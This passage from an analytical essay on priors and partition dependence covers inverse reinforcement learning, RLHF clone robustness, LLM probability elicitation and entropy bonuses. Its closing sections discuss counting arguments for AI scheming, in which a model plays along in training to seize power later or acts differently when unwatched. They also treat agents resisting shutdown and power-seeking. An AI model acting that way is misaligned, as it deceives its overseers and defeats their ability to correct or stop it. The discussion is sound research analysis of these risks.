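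Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward assuming that people have many options, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey suggest erring toward few. The experiments help to explain the disagreement, since a long list of options is safer with an expert and a short one is safer with a beginner. When the robot's list included everything the person could do and more, the robot did slightly better than with the true list, by 0.04 on average, if the person had access to the best path. If the person didn't, as with the coffee, the robot did worse by 0.23.

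Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the person is perfectly rational, a robot that assumes the person had too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing. If the robot assumes the person could only have done what they did, every reward function explains the choice equally well, so the posterior equals the prior. The robot's conclusions then depend entirely on whether its designer used w, 1/w or log w.

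### How much does a wrong model matter?

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so Hong and colleagues ask how much error in the model carries over to the inferred rewards. They first show that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small change to the model, measured by relative entropy, can make the inferred reward weights badly wrong. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, which is an unlikely kind of error.

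Their second result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2/c) × relative entropy between the person's behaviour and the model

where c measures how sharply the data distinguish between weights. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated gridworlds and in a lunar landing game with human players, where small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

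For the two buses, the relative entropy at the true rewards is only 0.059. If we know that the true gap is between 0 and ln 2, the theorem limits the squared error to 0.53. The actual squared error is 0.48, so miscounting the options produces an error almost as large as the theorem allows.

Another approach, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), doesn't use the choice formula. It assumes only that each person's average reward falls below the best possible by no more than a set limit, and keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits. If the commuter falls short by at most ε, the rewards for car and bus differ by at most 2ε in either direction. On a fixed reward scale, splitting the bus by colour doesn't change this range, because it changes neither the best reward nor the average.

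Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which a maximum entropy estimate keeps a fixed error while their set approaches the right rewards. But someone has to supply ε, and the set always includes a reward function that assigns everything the same reward. A system that acts on a single reward function therefore needs a further rule for choosing one.

### Preference training of language models

Developers of language models use a two-option version of the Boltzmann-rational model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns scores that fit

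P(x preferred to y) = exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model. An annotator never sees "car", "red bus" and "blue bus" together, but the data set can contain many near-copies of one answer. If all annotators had the same rewards and followed the formula, the scores would eventually converge to those rewards despite the copies. The copies matter when annotators have different rewards and one set of scores has to summarise them all.

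*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the standard estimate, which penalizes large scores and ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the data. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Romance beats each of the others 60% of the time, and art beats food 70% of the time. Romance then wins 60% of its comparisons and art wins 55%. If someone adds two near-copies of the food description, romance still wins 60%, but art now wins 62.5% and comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

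Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very close to an existing one barely changes the scores. They prove that the standard estimate fails this test. Their alternative represents each answer as a point in space and weights it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer. Suppose the space is a square, with answers at three of its corners. An answer at the corner (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. If someone adds another at (0.9, 1), the first answer's weight falls to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395, while the weights of the other two change little. This method is robust to approximate clones provided that each person gives similar answers similar rewards.

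Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator. With the standard method, romance scored highest on average in the original data, but art scored highest after they added clones. With the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same. They say this case study does not show how often clones cause trouble in practice.

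The weighting solves duplicates by choosing a base measure that is flat over the space of answers. That space comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for each text. A different embedding that stretched differences in tone and squeezed differences in topic would change the answers' weights. The theorem would hold for both embeddings, but the learned rewards could differ. A large region of the space also isn't necessarily important. Procaccia and colleagues got similar results when they changed the boundaries of the space, and they note that other weightings could also work.

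*RLHF and IIA* (2023) makes a related criticism of the standard formula. In its example, a person chooses between the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Because "feline" means almost the same as "cat", adding it should not make "dog" less likely to be chosen, but the models behind current training methods imply that it does. A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), treats robustness to approximate clones (near-duplicate options) as a natural first benchmark for methods that learn rewards from comparisons.

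### In defence of the Boltzmann rule

The duplicate problem comes from a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ratio of two options' probabilities stay the same whatever else is on the list. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, regards this property as a merit for designing artificial agents, because engineers can add or remove actions without readjusting the agent's preferences among the rest.

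Pitis also shows that the property leads to the exponential formula. Suppose the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the difference d in their values, and call it ψ(d). For three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. Therefore

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If better options are always more probable, the only solutions are ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β positive, which gives the Boltzmann rule. The argument works only with three or more options, so it does not justify the Bradley–Terry model for pairs.

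This argument is about how an agent should choose, so the experiment with paths around an obstacle does not refute it. The experiment does count against using the rule to infer what people value. Pitis also accepts that the rule is bad when options overlap. For example, if a language model has ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all equally good, the rule gives the paraphrases together 91% of the probability.

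As a remedy, Pitis recommends the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It sorts similar options into groups, and n equally good options in a group count as nˢ options, where s is usually between 0 and 1. Setting s = 1 gives the Boltzmann rule, and setting s = 0 treats the group as a single option. Bobu and colleagues' result for three similar paths corresponds to an s of about 0.26.

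Someone still has to decide how to group the options. Pitis notes that continuous actions also require a choice of reference measure. Pitis cites Shore and Johnson's theorem as independent support for the exponential form, but that theorem takes a prior over the options as given, so it does not determine whether two buses should count as one option or two.

### Why simplicity cannot separate values from errors

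All the methods above assume something about how people fall short of their aims. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that looking for the simplest explanation of what people do is not enough to learn their values and their errors together.

We can think of behaviour as the output of a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into actions. Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same actions. The user who spills 75% of the coffee may want the cup upright and be clumsy, or may want exactly 75% of the coffee on the floor and be perfectly skilled. They may also want to spill coffee but systematically act against their own wishes, or have no wishes and just move the joystick that way.

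Preferring short programs does not exclude the strange explanations. Running a program for the sensible explanation shows what the person would do in each situation. A few more lines then define a reward for doing exactly that and a planner that always maximises reward. The strange explanation is therefore longer by at most a fixed number of bits, however complicated the person is. It may even be much shorter, because it needs to encode only the behaviour, not which parts of it were mistakes.

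*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises the result by saying that a learner biased towards joint simplicity will always face such degenerate solutions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) emphasises the possibility that people act to minimise the satisfaction of their preferences. The Boltzmann formula cannot exclude this possibility, because it contains β and r only as a product, and reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. If the prior gives each pair (β, r) the same probability as its reversal (−β, −r), the system will remain evenly split between a set of values and its opposite, however many choices it observes.

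One possible reply is that the fixed number of bits still allows the sensible explanation to be shorter than the reversed one in some programming languages. But the reversed explanation is shorter in others, and observing more behaviour would not correct the odds between the two.

Choosing between them requires assumptions about people. One is that β is positive, which means that people do better by their own values than they would by choosing at random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend models in which people make mistakes because they have limited time and capacity for thinking. Such models can draw on psychology experiments, and they make it hard to explain why someone would work to get what they least want.

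## What happens when an AI system puts a prior on states of the world?

Before a system can forecast or plan, someone has to decide which states of the world and which actions it will distinguish. Listing more states or actions can change a forecast or a robot's movements, just as listing more colours of bus changed the values a model inferred. Psychologists first measured the effect on forecasts by studying people.

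### How people divide up a question

In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked students how probable it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. The median answer was 0.30. When they asked how probable it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, the median was 0.15. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two cases (Sunday is hotter or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. This tendency to move towards equal probabilities for whatever cases a question brings to mind is called partition dependence.

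Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the study with 603 Americans and mostly found the same pattern, though weaker. The medians for Sunday were 24% and 15%. But the wording did not reliably change estimates of whether one stock would rise more than the other 29 in an index, or the share of people who preferred a $50 bet on that stock to a certain $10. In 2003, the two-case wording had raised that share from 11% to 23%. Unlike the replication, the original study paid some participants according to their choices.

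The effect also appears when a questionnaire lists the cases explicitly. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how large the society would be in five years. Some saw "more than 1,000" as one of five ranges, while others saw it split into four of the five. They also asked business students about two stock indexes. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, give the medians:

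| Event | Equal shares, unsplit and split | Median answers, unsplit and split | Implied weight on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% | 1 |
| NASDAQ index at 4,000 or below | 25%, 75% | 25%, 50% | 0.5 |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 20%, 80% | 12%, 27% | 0.25 |

The last column assumes that each answer is a weighted average of an equal share and the person's own belief, much like the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index and gave exactly the answers that the principle of indifference prescribes. They knew more about the NASDAQ, and the effect was smaller.

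Listing several business schools as separate options raised their total probability, but naming them within a single option did not. This suggests that a longer list does more than remind people of possibilities they had forgotten. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb therefore describe people's habit of spreading probability evenly across the listed options as a "maximum entropy heuristic".

Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, makes the connection exact. A person with belief π reports the distribution μ that minimises

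λ KL(μ ‖ π) + (1 − λ) KL(μ ‖ u)

where KL is relative entropy and u gives every listed case an equal share. The solution is

μ(E) = π(E)^λ / Σ π(E′)^λ

If λ = 1, people report what they believe, and if λ = 0, they report the maximum entropy distribution over the listed cases. Suppose someone thinks a stock index has a 50% chance of ending the year above 7,000, a 25% chance of ending between 6,500 and 7,000, and a 25% chance of ending lower. With λ = 0.5, they report 50% for "above 7,000" if the list combines the two lower ranges into one case, but 41% if it lists them separately. Suleymanov found that no single λ fits the experimental data for every partition.

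People's probability judgments depend on how the possibilities are partitioned, even when they give a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found this dependence in both their lower and upper probabilities, although ranges such as Walley's could avoid it.

### Splitting and merging options for AI models

Some recent AI models answer a multiple-choice question with a probability for each option instead of text, so that other software can use the numbers directly. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested a family of these models on 1,050 questions about images, then asked the questions again with some options merged. The probability of "A or B" should equal the sum of the probabilities of A and B, but on average it was 11.5 percentage points below that sum in the smallest model, which has 0.85 billion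 parameters, and 5.4 points below it in the largest, which has 26 billion.

One question was about where a guitar was relative to a dog. The smallest model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98. When "upper left" and "bottom right" became one option, the model gave that option only 0.31 and chose "center" instead.

A pull towards equal shares can't explain this answer, because an equal share of two options would be 0.5. In Suleymanov's model with a fixed λ between 0 and 1, a merged option always gets at least as much as any of its parts did. Yet in the smallest AI model, 31% of merged options got at least 5 points less than their most probable part. Noh and colleagues predicted the strength of a merged option better from an average of its parts than from their sum. This suggests that the model rates how well a phrase fits the picture rather than adding up cases.

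Training the model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6% but left its probabilities for merged options 12.3 points too low. Noh and colleagues then trained it on regrouped questions, using the sum of the targets for A and B as the target for "A or B". The average distance between its answers to regrouped questions and its original answers fell from 14.8 to 5.8 points, and its accuracy was 67.1%. This training makes the answers more consistent, but the targets still come from the original list of options, and a different list could have produced different targets.

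In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, a commercial model that also returns probabilities, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, only one of which applied, and they asked about each label separately. Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, so someone who bet on all three labels at those prices would be sure to lose money, like a person who accepts both answers to the wine and water problem.

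Jev's excess looks partly like partition dependence. Consistent answers would average 1/3 per label, but asking a yes-or-no question about each label could pull the average towards 1/2, and Jev's average was 0.38. The same pull should lower the average for "either of the other two labels" below 2/3, and Jev's was 0.62. But when Li and colleagues described the same event as "not" the first label, the average was 0.67, so the wording matters as well as the number of cases.

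By contrast, Qwen's probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71 when Li and colleagues read them from the first word of its answer. Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

The order of the options, or something else unrelated to their content, can also affect the probabilities a model assigns. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that decision models assign different probabilities to identical copies of an option. When a list contained no correct option, Jev and another model still chose one, with average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87.

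Forecasting systems face a similar problem if they query a language model about related events one at a time. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of inconsistent forecasts that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. It proposes reconciling such forecasts by reasoning over the evidence behind both. However, the way evidence is grouped can also affect the answer. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with six models, in which splitting the same content into more records added 10 to 33 percentage points to its weight and wrongly merging records removed 9 to 32 points.

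Language models do not reliably start from equal probabilities, even when the list of options is clear. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studied models that had to pick a number with no reason to prefer any. In all 15 pairs, the version trained to follow instructions was further from equal probabilities than the version without that training. One instruction-trained model put practically all its probability on 17. By contrast, in *D-Models and E-Models* (2026), most models came close to equal frequencies when asked to generate random samples from a set of values.

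### Asking a language model for a prior

Statisticians can also ask a language model to supply a prior based on what it has learned about a subject. Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for priors on the causes of heart disease and the strength of concrete. The models produced both weakly and moderately informative priors, but many of the moderately informative ones were too confident and agreed poorly with the data.

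When a language model is asked for a prior, the request fixes the variables. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) uses a request for a normal prior on the effect of each feature, measured in standard deviations. This makes the prior independent of the units, but it still depends on the population. If ages have a standard deviation of 5 years among students and 20 years among all adults, the same prior implies an effect per year four times as large for students (assuming the outcome varies equally in both groups). Standardising also doesn't determine whether to use age or its logarithm. A second version of the request hides the names of the features, so any difference between the two sets of priors comes from the model's knowledge of the subject.

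Researchers can also infer a model's prior from its judgments without asking for it directly. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) use each judgment to generate the data for the next. For example, the model sees some coin tosses and estimates the chance of heads, the researcher generates new tosses from that estimate, and the process repeats. If the model draws its estimates from the posterior, the long-run distribution of those estimates is the prior. The priors they obtained from GPT-4 were broadly similar to human ones for causes, proportions and everyday quantities.

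A model's stated prior may differ from the one its predictions imply. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes how to check for this by asking the model for predictions, fitting simple linear models to them, and comparing the result with the stated prior.

### Entropy bonuses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. If Q(a) is the expected future reward from action a, the agent chooses probabilities π(a) that maximise

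Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The solution is exp(Q(a)/α)/Z, the same form as Jaynes's, and the maximum is α log Z.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right, both are equally good, and it presses each button with equal probability. With one button for each direction, it turns left half the time. With three buttons for left and one for right, it turns left three quarters of the time, because each duplicate button adds to the probability of turning left.

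Duplicate actions can also attract the agent to a place. With one action the maximum is Q, and with n copies of it the maximum is Q + α log n. If α = 0.5, having ten identical buttons instead of one raises the maximum by 1.15 units of reward. An agent that counts future bonuses would give up almost that much real reward to reach the ten buttons.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose maximising the entropy of the next state rather than the entropy of the action. When the robot presses its four buttons at random, three of which turn it left, the entropy of its actions is 1.39 nats. Of this, 0.82 comes from which left button it presses and 0.56 from where it goes. Maximising only the entropy of where it goes makes the robot turn left half the time, however many buttons there are. Baram and colleagues tested algorithms that reduce action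 redundancy on an artificial environment with many duplicate actions, Atari games and simulated robots.

This solution depends on how the system distinguishes states. Agents that use camera images often measure how widely their experiences spread in a neural network's feature space. If the network maps a kitchen to nine times as much of that space as a hallway, an agent that only maximises entropy in the feature space will spend 90% of its time in the kitchen. Retraining the network can change these sizes, and therefore what counts as thorough exploration.

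The entropy of continuous actions also depends on units. Multiplying an action by 10 adds log 10, or about 2.3, to its entropy, and doing this for six motors adds 13.8. If α is fixed, this constant doesn't change the best action at a given step, but it rewards the agent for every additional step, which matters if the agent can make the task last longer.

Some algorithms instead fix a target entropy and adjust α to reach it. A common target is −1 per dimension. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ has an entropy of 1.42 + log σ, so this target requires a σ of about 0.089. For a steering control that runs from −1 to 1, σ is then 4.5% of the range. If an engineer rescales the control to run from −10 to 10 but keeps the target, σ is only 0.45% of the range, and the robot explores a tenth as widely.

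As with the tiles, a nonlinear change of variable moves the optimum, even if α is fixed. If every speed from 0 to 1 is equally good, the agent chooses a speed below 0.5 half the time when the bonus is computed over speed, but a quarter of the time when it is computed over kinetic energy.

### When the model of the world changes

A system may also replace its ontology, the set of states and things in its model of the world, with a better one. A goal that refers to things in the old ontology may then have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011) first described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc argued that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving such a crisis, and evaluated some possible approaches on examples.

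When an AI system changes how it describes the world, it also needs to translate its probabilities into the new description. Suppose a diagnostic system distinguishes only pump faults and valve faults, each with probability 1/2. Its new model distinguishes four kinds of pump fault and one kind of valve fault. Applying maximum entropy to the new list raises the probability of a pump fault to 4/5, although the system has no new evidence about the machine. Constraining the total probability of each original category to stay at 1/2 avoids this, and gives each kind of pump fault a probability of 1/8.

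This works only if each new case fits inside an old one. Suppose an old model counts whales as fish, and gives "fish" a probability of 0.6 and "land mammals" 0.4. In a new model, whales are mammals. The probability of a mammal is then 0.4 plus the probability of a whale. The old model never specified the probability of a whale, so the total could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. A system can classify its original photographs again only if it has kept them and not just the totals.

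In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for people who become aware of new possibilities. The rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If the diagnostic system learns that wiring can also fail, pump and valve faults stay equally probable. But the rule does not determine whether a wiring fault should get a probability of 1/3 or 1/100.

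Solomonoff's prior includes every computable model from the start, so a system that used it would never have to add one. But the initial weights would still depend on the reference machine, and the system would still have to find the things its goal refers to in whichever model predicted best. For example, it could learn from more observations how many whales there are, but not whether an instruction to protect fish was meant to include them.

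## Do arguments that count possible AI goals depend on the counting?

Some arguments about the dangers of AI put a prior on the goals an AI system might acquire. The reasoning is that most possible goals are ones nobody intended, so an advanced AI will probably end up with one of those. "Most" has a definite meaning only given a way of counting goals, and the count is useful for prediction only if training produces goals with probabilities that match the count.

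### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a detailed version of this argument. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. Several kinds of model would earn a high reward:

- a model that wants to collect gold coins during the episode
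- a model that wants something closely related, such as round gold objects
- a model that wants the reward itself
- a schemer that wants something else in the long run, such as as many paperclips as possible, and collects coins because that will help it gain power later

The first three need fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it. So there are "more" schemers than other models with a high reward, and we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

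Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully accept it, because training may favour one kind of model over another. He compares it to guessing where Bob had dinner. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, counting restaurants gives a probability of 0.83 that Bob ate Chinese food, but counting cuisines gives 1/3. In the same way, counting goals makes a schemer almost certain, counting the four kinds of model gives 1/4, and counting only "schemer" and "not a schemer" gives 1/2. Carlsmith notes that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a count.

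A count also leaves out how strongly training selects. Very few arrangements of car parts make a working car, but factories routinely build cars. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million. But this works only if the steps favour models that don't scheme, and schemers also earn a high reward. Carlsmith thinks the most promising difference for training to select on is that schemers have to do extra reasoning, which uses computation.

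Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. He would not give similar weight to a model performing well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since only a very specific goal leads to that behaviour. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

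### The same argument for memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. In each, the step from "there are more models like this" to "training will probably produce one" relies on the principle of indifference. They point out that this principle gives contradictory answers in cases like Bertrand's, depending on how one divides the outcomes.

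They also show that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that training should produce networks that only memorise their training examples. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, but one that only memorises can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are more functions of the second kind.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data perfectly. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets more than half of the other problems right. Generalisation would therefore be practically impossible under a uniform prior over functions, but networks trained on this problem do generalise.

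Neural networks can represent the functions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds.

This refutes the strict argument if that argument treats all functions alike, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. It is less effective against the hazy argument. Before large networks succeeded, many researchers expected them to memorise, and giving that possibility substantial weight was not obviously a mistake. The fact that networks generalise is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents memorising also works against schemers. It may not. Unlike a network that memorises, a schemer doesn't behave arbitrarily on new inputs. It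 pursues the same goal before and after training, and its behaviour changes because its opportunities have changed.

Belrose and Pope also give reasons to think training disfavours schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate depends on such reasons, because rejecting the principle of indifference only removes an argument for scheming and doesn't make scheming improbable.

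One could defend counting goals with Huemer's rule that indifference applies only to the variables that explain the others. Under this rule, if an AI system stores its goal in a separate component, and this goal explains its behaviour, we should count goals rather than functions. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a component. They also argue that even a system with an explicit objective may not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many surgical plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's administrators into cancelling all future surgery.

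The planner shows that an internal score can poorly describe what a system does as a whole, but not that this is true of every system. A person who buys a ticket to Lisbon because they want to go there has an explicit goal that explains the purchase, and an AI agent that makes long plans might be similar. Carlsmith himself thinks it quite likely that a model's goals will be hard to separate from its habits and abilities, and says this complicates some accounts of how scheming arises.

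### Counting networks or programs

In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued for a corrected count. One correction is to count the settings of a network's weights instead of the functions it could compute. Simple functions correspond to more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it could still favour schemers.

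Another commenter described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing, because a shorter specification leaves more bits that can take any value. Suppose 20 bits of a program determine a model's goal. If helpfulness requires 15 particular bits, the other five are free, so 32 settings give a helpful model. If it takes only 10 bits to say "pursue whatever the remaining bits describe, and play along in training", then 1,024 settings give a schemer, and the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of scheming.

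However, the odds depend on the programming language. If a second language has an 8-bit code for helpfulness and still needs 10 bits for scheming, 4,096 settings give a helpful model, and the odds are 4 to 1 against scheming. Belrose and Pope make a related objection to arguments from simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in a language where likely hypotheses have short descriptions, then calling schemers simple only restates the claim that they are likely.

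Carlsmith doubts that simplicity makes much difference. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up at most a millionth of the model. More importantly, the model needs these concepts to understand the world whatever its goal is, so a goal adds only a pointer to the right concept. If all the pointers to the 10,000 concepts are equally long, each takes about 13 bits, and no goal is simpler than another.

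We don't have to choose a description language for an actual network, because its architecture and the distribution of its starting weights already determine a measure over its possible settings. Bertrand's chord problem lacks such a measure because it doesn't specify how to draw the chords. Carlsmith also notes that a real computer allows only finitely many settings. Once we agree on what counts as a schemer, the share of high-reward settings that are schemers is therefore a definite number. But nobody knows how to estimate this share for a large model, and it would predict the result of training only if gradient descent sampled roughly at random from the high-reward settings. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes also matters.

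### Can training tell the goals apart?

Commenters also disagreed about what the training data can reveal. One cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal, even though countless strange goals also fit the new data.

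The reply was that this agent could not scheme. A model that understands its situation could have almost any long-term goal and still give the right answers in training, because doing so serves that goal. More examples of good behaviour then don't distinguish a schemer from a model with the intended goal, just as testing more volunteers doesn't show how many of the people who refuse a test are ill. The count of goals matters much more in this case, because the estimated probability of scheming depends on the prior where data would otherwise determine it.

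This applies only to the behaviour that developers reward. Schemers may reason more slowly or change their behaviour when they think nobody is watching, and researchers can look for either. The reply also assumes that the model already has a long-term goal and the ability to scheme, so it doesn't show whether training would produce such a model.

### Are friendly goals rare on every measure?

Some defenders accept that a count needs a measure but deny that the choice of measure makes much difference. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that under every measure that seems reasonable, an AI system would care about things other than human values, and that making friendly goals common would require building a lot of specific information about human values into the measure.

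If this means that *almost all* measures make friendly goals rare, it is another counting argument, now about measures. It needs a distribution over measures, as the attempt to average over Bertrand's answers needed a distribution over distributions. We can choose the distribution over measures to favour those that make friendly goals common.

A better version of the argument lists the measures we have reason to take seriously and checks each one, instead of counting measures. If friendly goals have a probability below one in a thousand on every measure on the list, we don't need to know which measure is right. This is a strong argument about a network with random weights, since nobody expects such a network to care about people by accident. But developers train the networks they release on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, which puts a lot of specific information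 about human values into the process. Any list meant to predict the result must include measures that take this training into account, and these are the ones people disagree about.

### Averaging over reward functions

Another argument is that an AI with almost any goal might seek power, because many goals are easier to achieve with more power. One way to make this precise is to average over reward functions.

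Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that the agent prefers to stay on is 3/4.

This result doesn't depend on the parameterization of reward. Replacing each reward by its cube or its exponential doesn't change which outcome is best, so rewards with a uniform, normal or exponential distribution all give 3/4. The rewards don't need to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best outcome requires staying on. So for any starting distribution, weighting all the ways of assigning its rewards to the outcomes equally gives 3/4. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved similar but more general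 theorems about power-seeking.

The probability that the agent prefers to stay on depends on how we list the outcomes. If we merge the three outcomes of staying on into one, the probability falls to 1/2. If we instead distinguish five ways of being switched off and let the agent choose among them, it is 3/8. The probability also depends on treating the outcomes alike. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, but the agent loses 0.5 for resisting being switched off, it prefers to stay on with probability 0.27. Training can create this kind of asymmetry, and shuffling the rewards removes it.

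The strength of the incentive also depends on the distribution. The best of three outcomes is worth on average 1.5 times as much as a single outcome with uniform rewards, and 1.83 times as much with exponential rewards. A penalty that deters an agent with uniform rewards might therefore not deter one with exponential rewards.

If one option lets an agent reach everything that another does and more, with no added drawbacks, then it is at least as good for any goal that concerns only outcomes. This holds for every distribution over goals, so it doesn't depend on counting them. But many real options can't be ranked this way, such as one that leads to wealth without political influence and another that leads to influence without wealth. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range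 of goals. He adds that the claim may not predict much, because without substantial information about an agent's goals we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, since such power would let an agent reach almost every outcome that any other option offers.

An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that arguments for power-seeking often conflate power being useful to an agent with the agent pursuing it. Agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems care so little about its consequences that they would disempower humanity to gain power. In the example with four outcomes, this means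 finding the size of the penalty for resisting, which can't be done by averaging over the outcomes' rewards.

### Probabilities of an unprecedented catastrophe

The post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) extends the problem from goals to the overall probability that AI causes a catastrophe. It considers two ideal reasoners who use Solomonoff's prior with different programming languages. For example, one language might make it easy to describe AI as an incoming asteroid (Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison), and the other as risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die (Nick Bostrom's). The post argues that the two reasoners could see the same evidence and still give very different probabilities of catastrophe.

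Its central inequality divides models of the future into a high-risk group, which gives catastrophe a probability of p_H, and a low-risk group, which gives it p_L. Suppose that, after taking the evidence into account, the first language favours the high-risk group by at least m bits and the second favours the low-risk group by at least m bits. If other models have a total weight of ε in each language, the two probabilities of catastrophe differ by at least

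(1 − ε)(p_H − p_L)(2^m − 1)/(2^m + 1) − ε

An advantage of m bits means odds of 2^m to 1, so without the other models the high-risk group would get a share of at least 2^m/(2^m + 1) in the first language and at most 1/(2^m + 1) in the second. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the fraction in the formula. The other models reduce the combined weight of the two groups to 1 − ε and can narrow the gap by at most a further ε. With p_H = 0.9, p_L = 0.05, m = 3 and ε = 0.02, the probabilities differ by at least 0.63.

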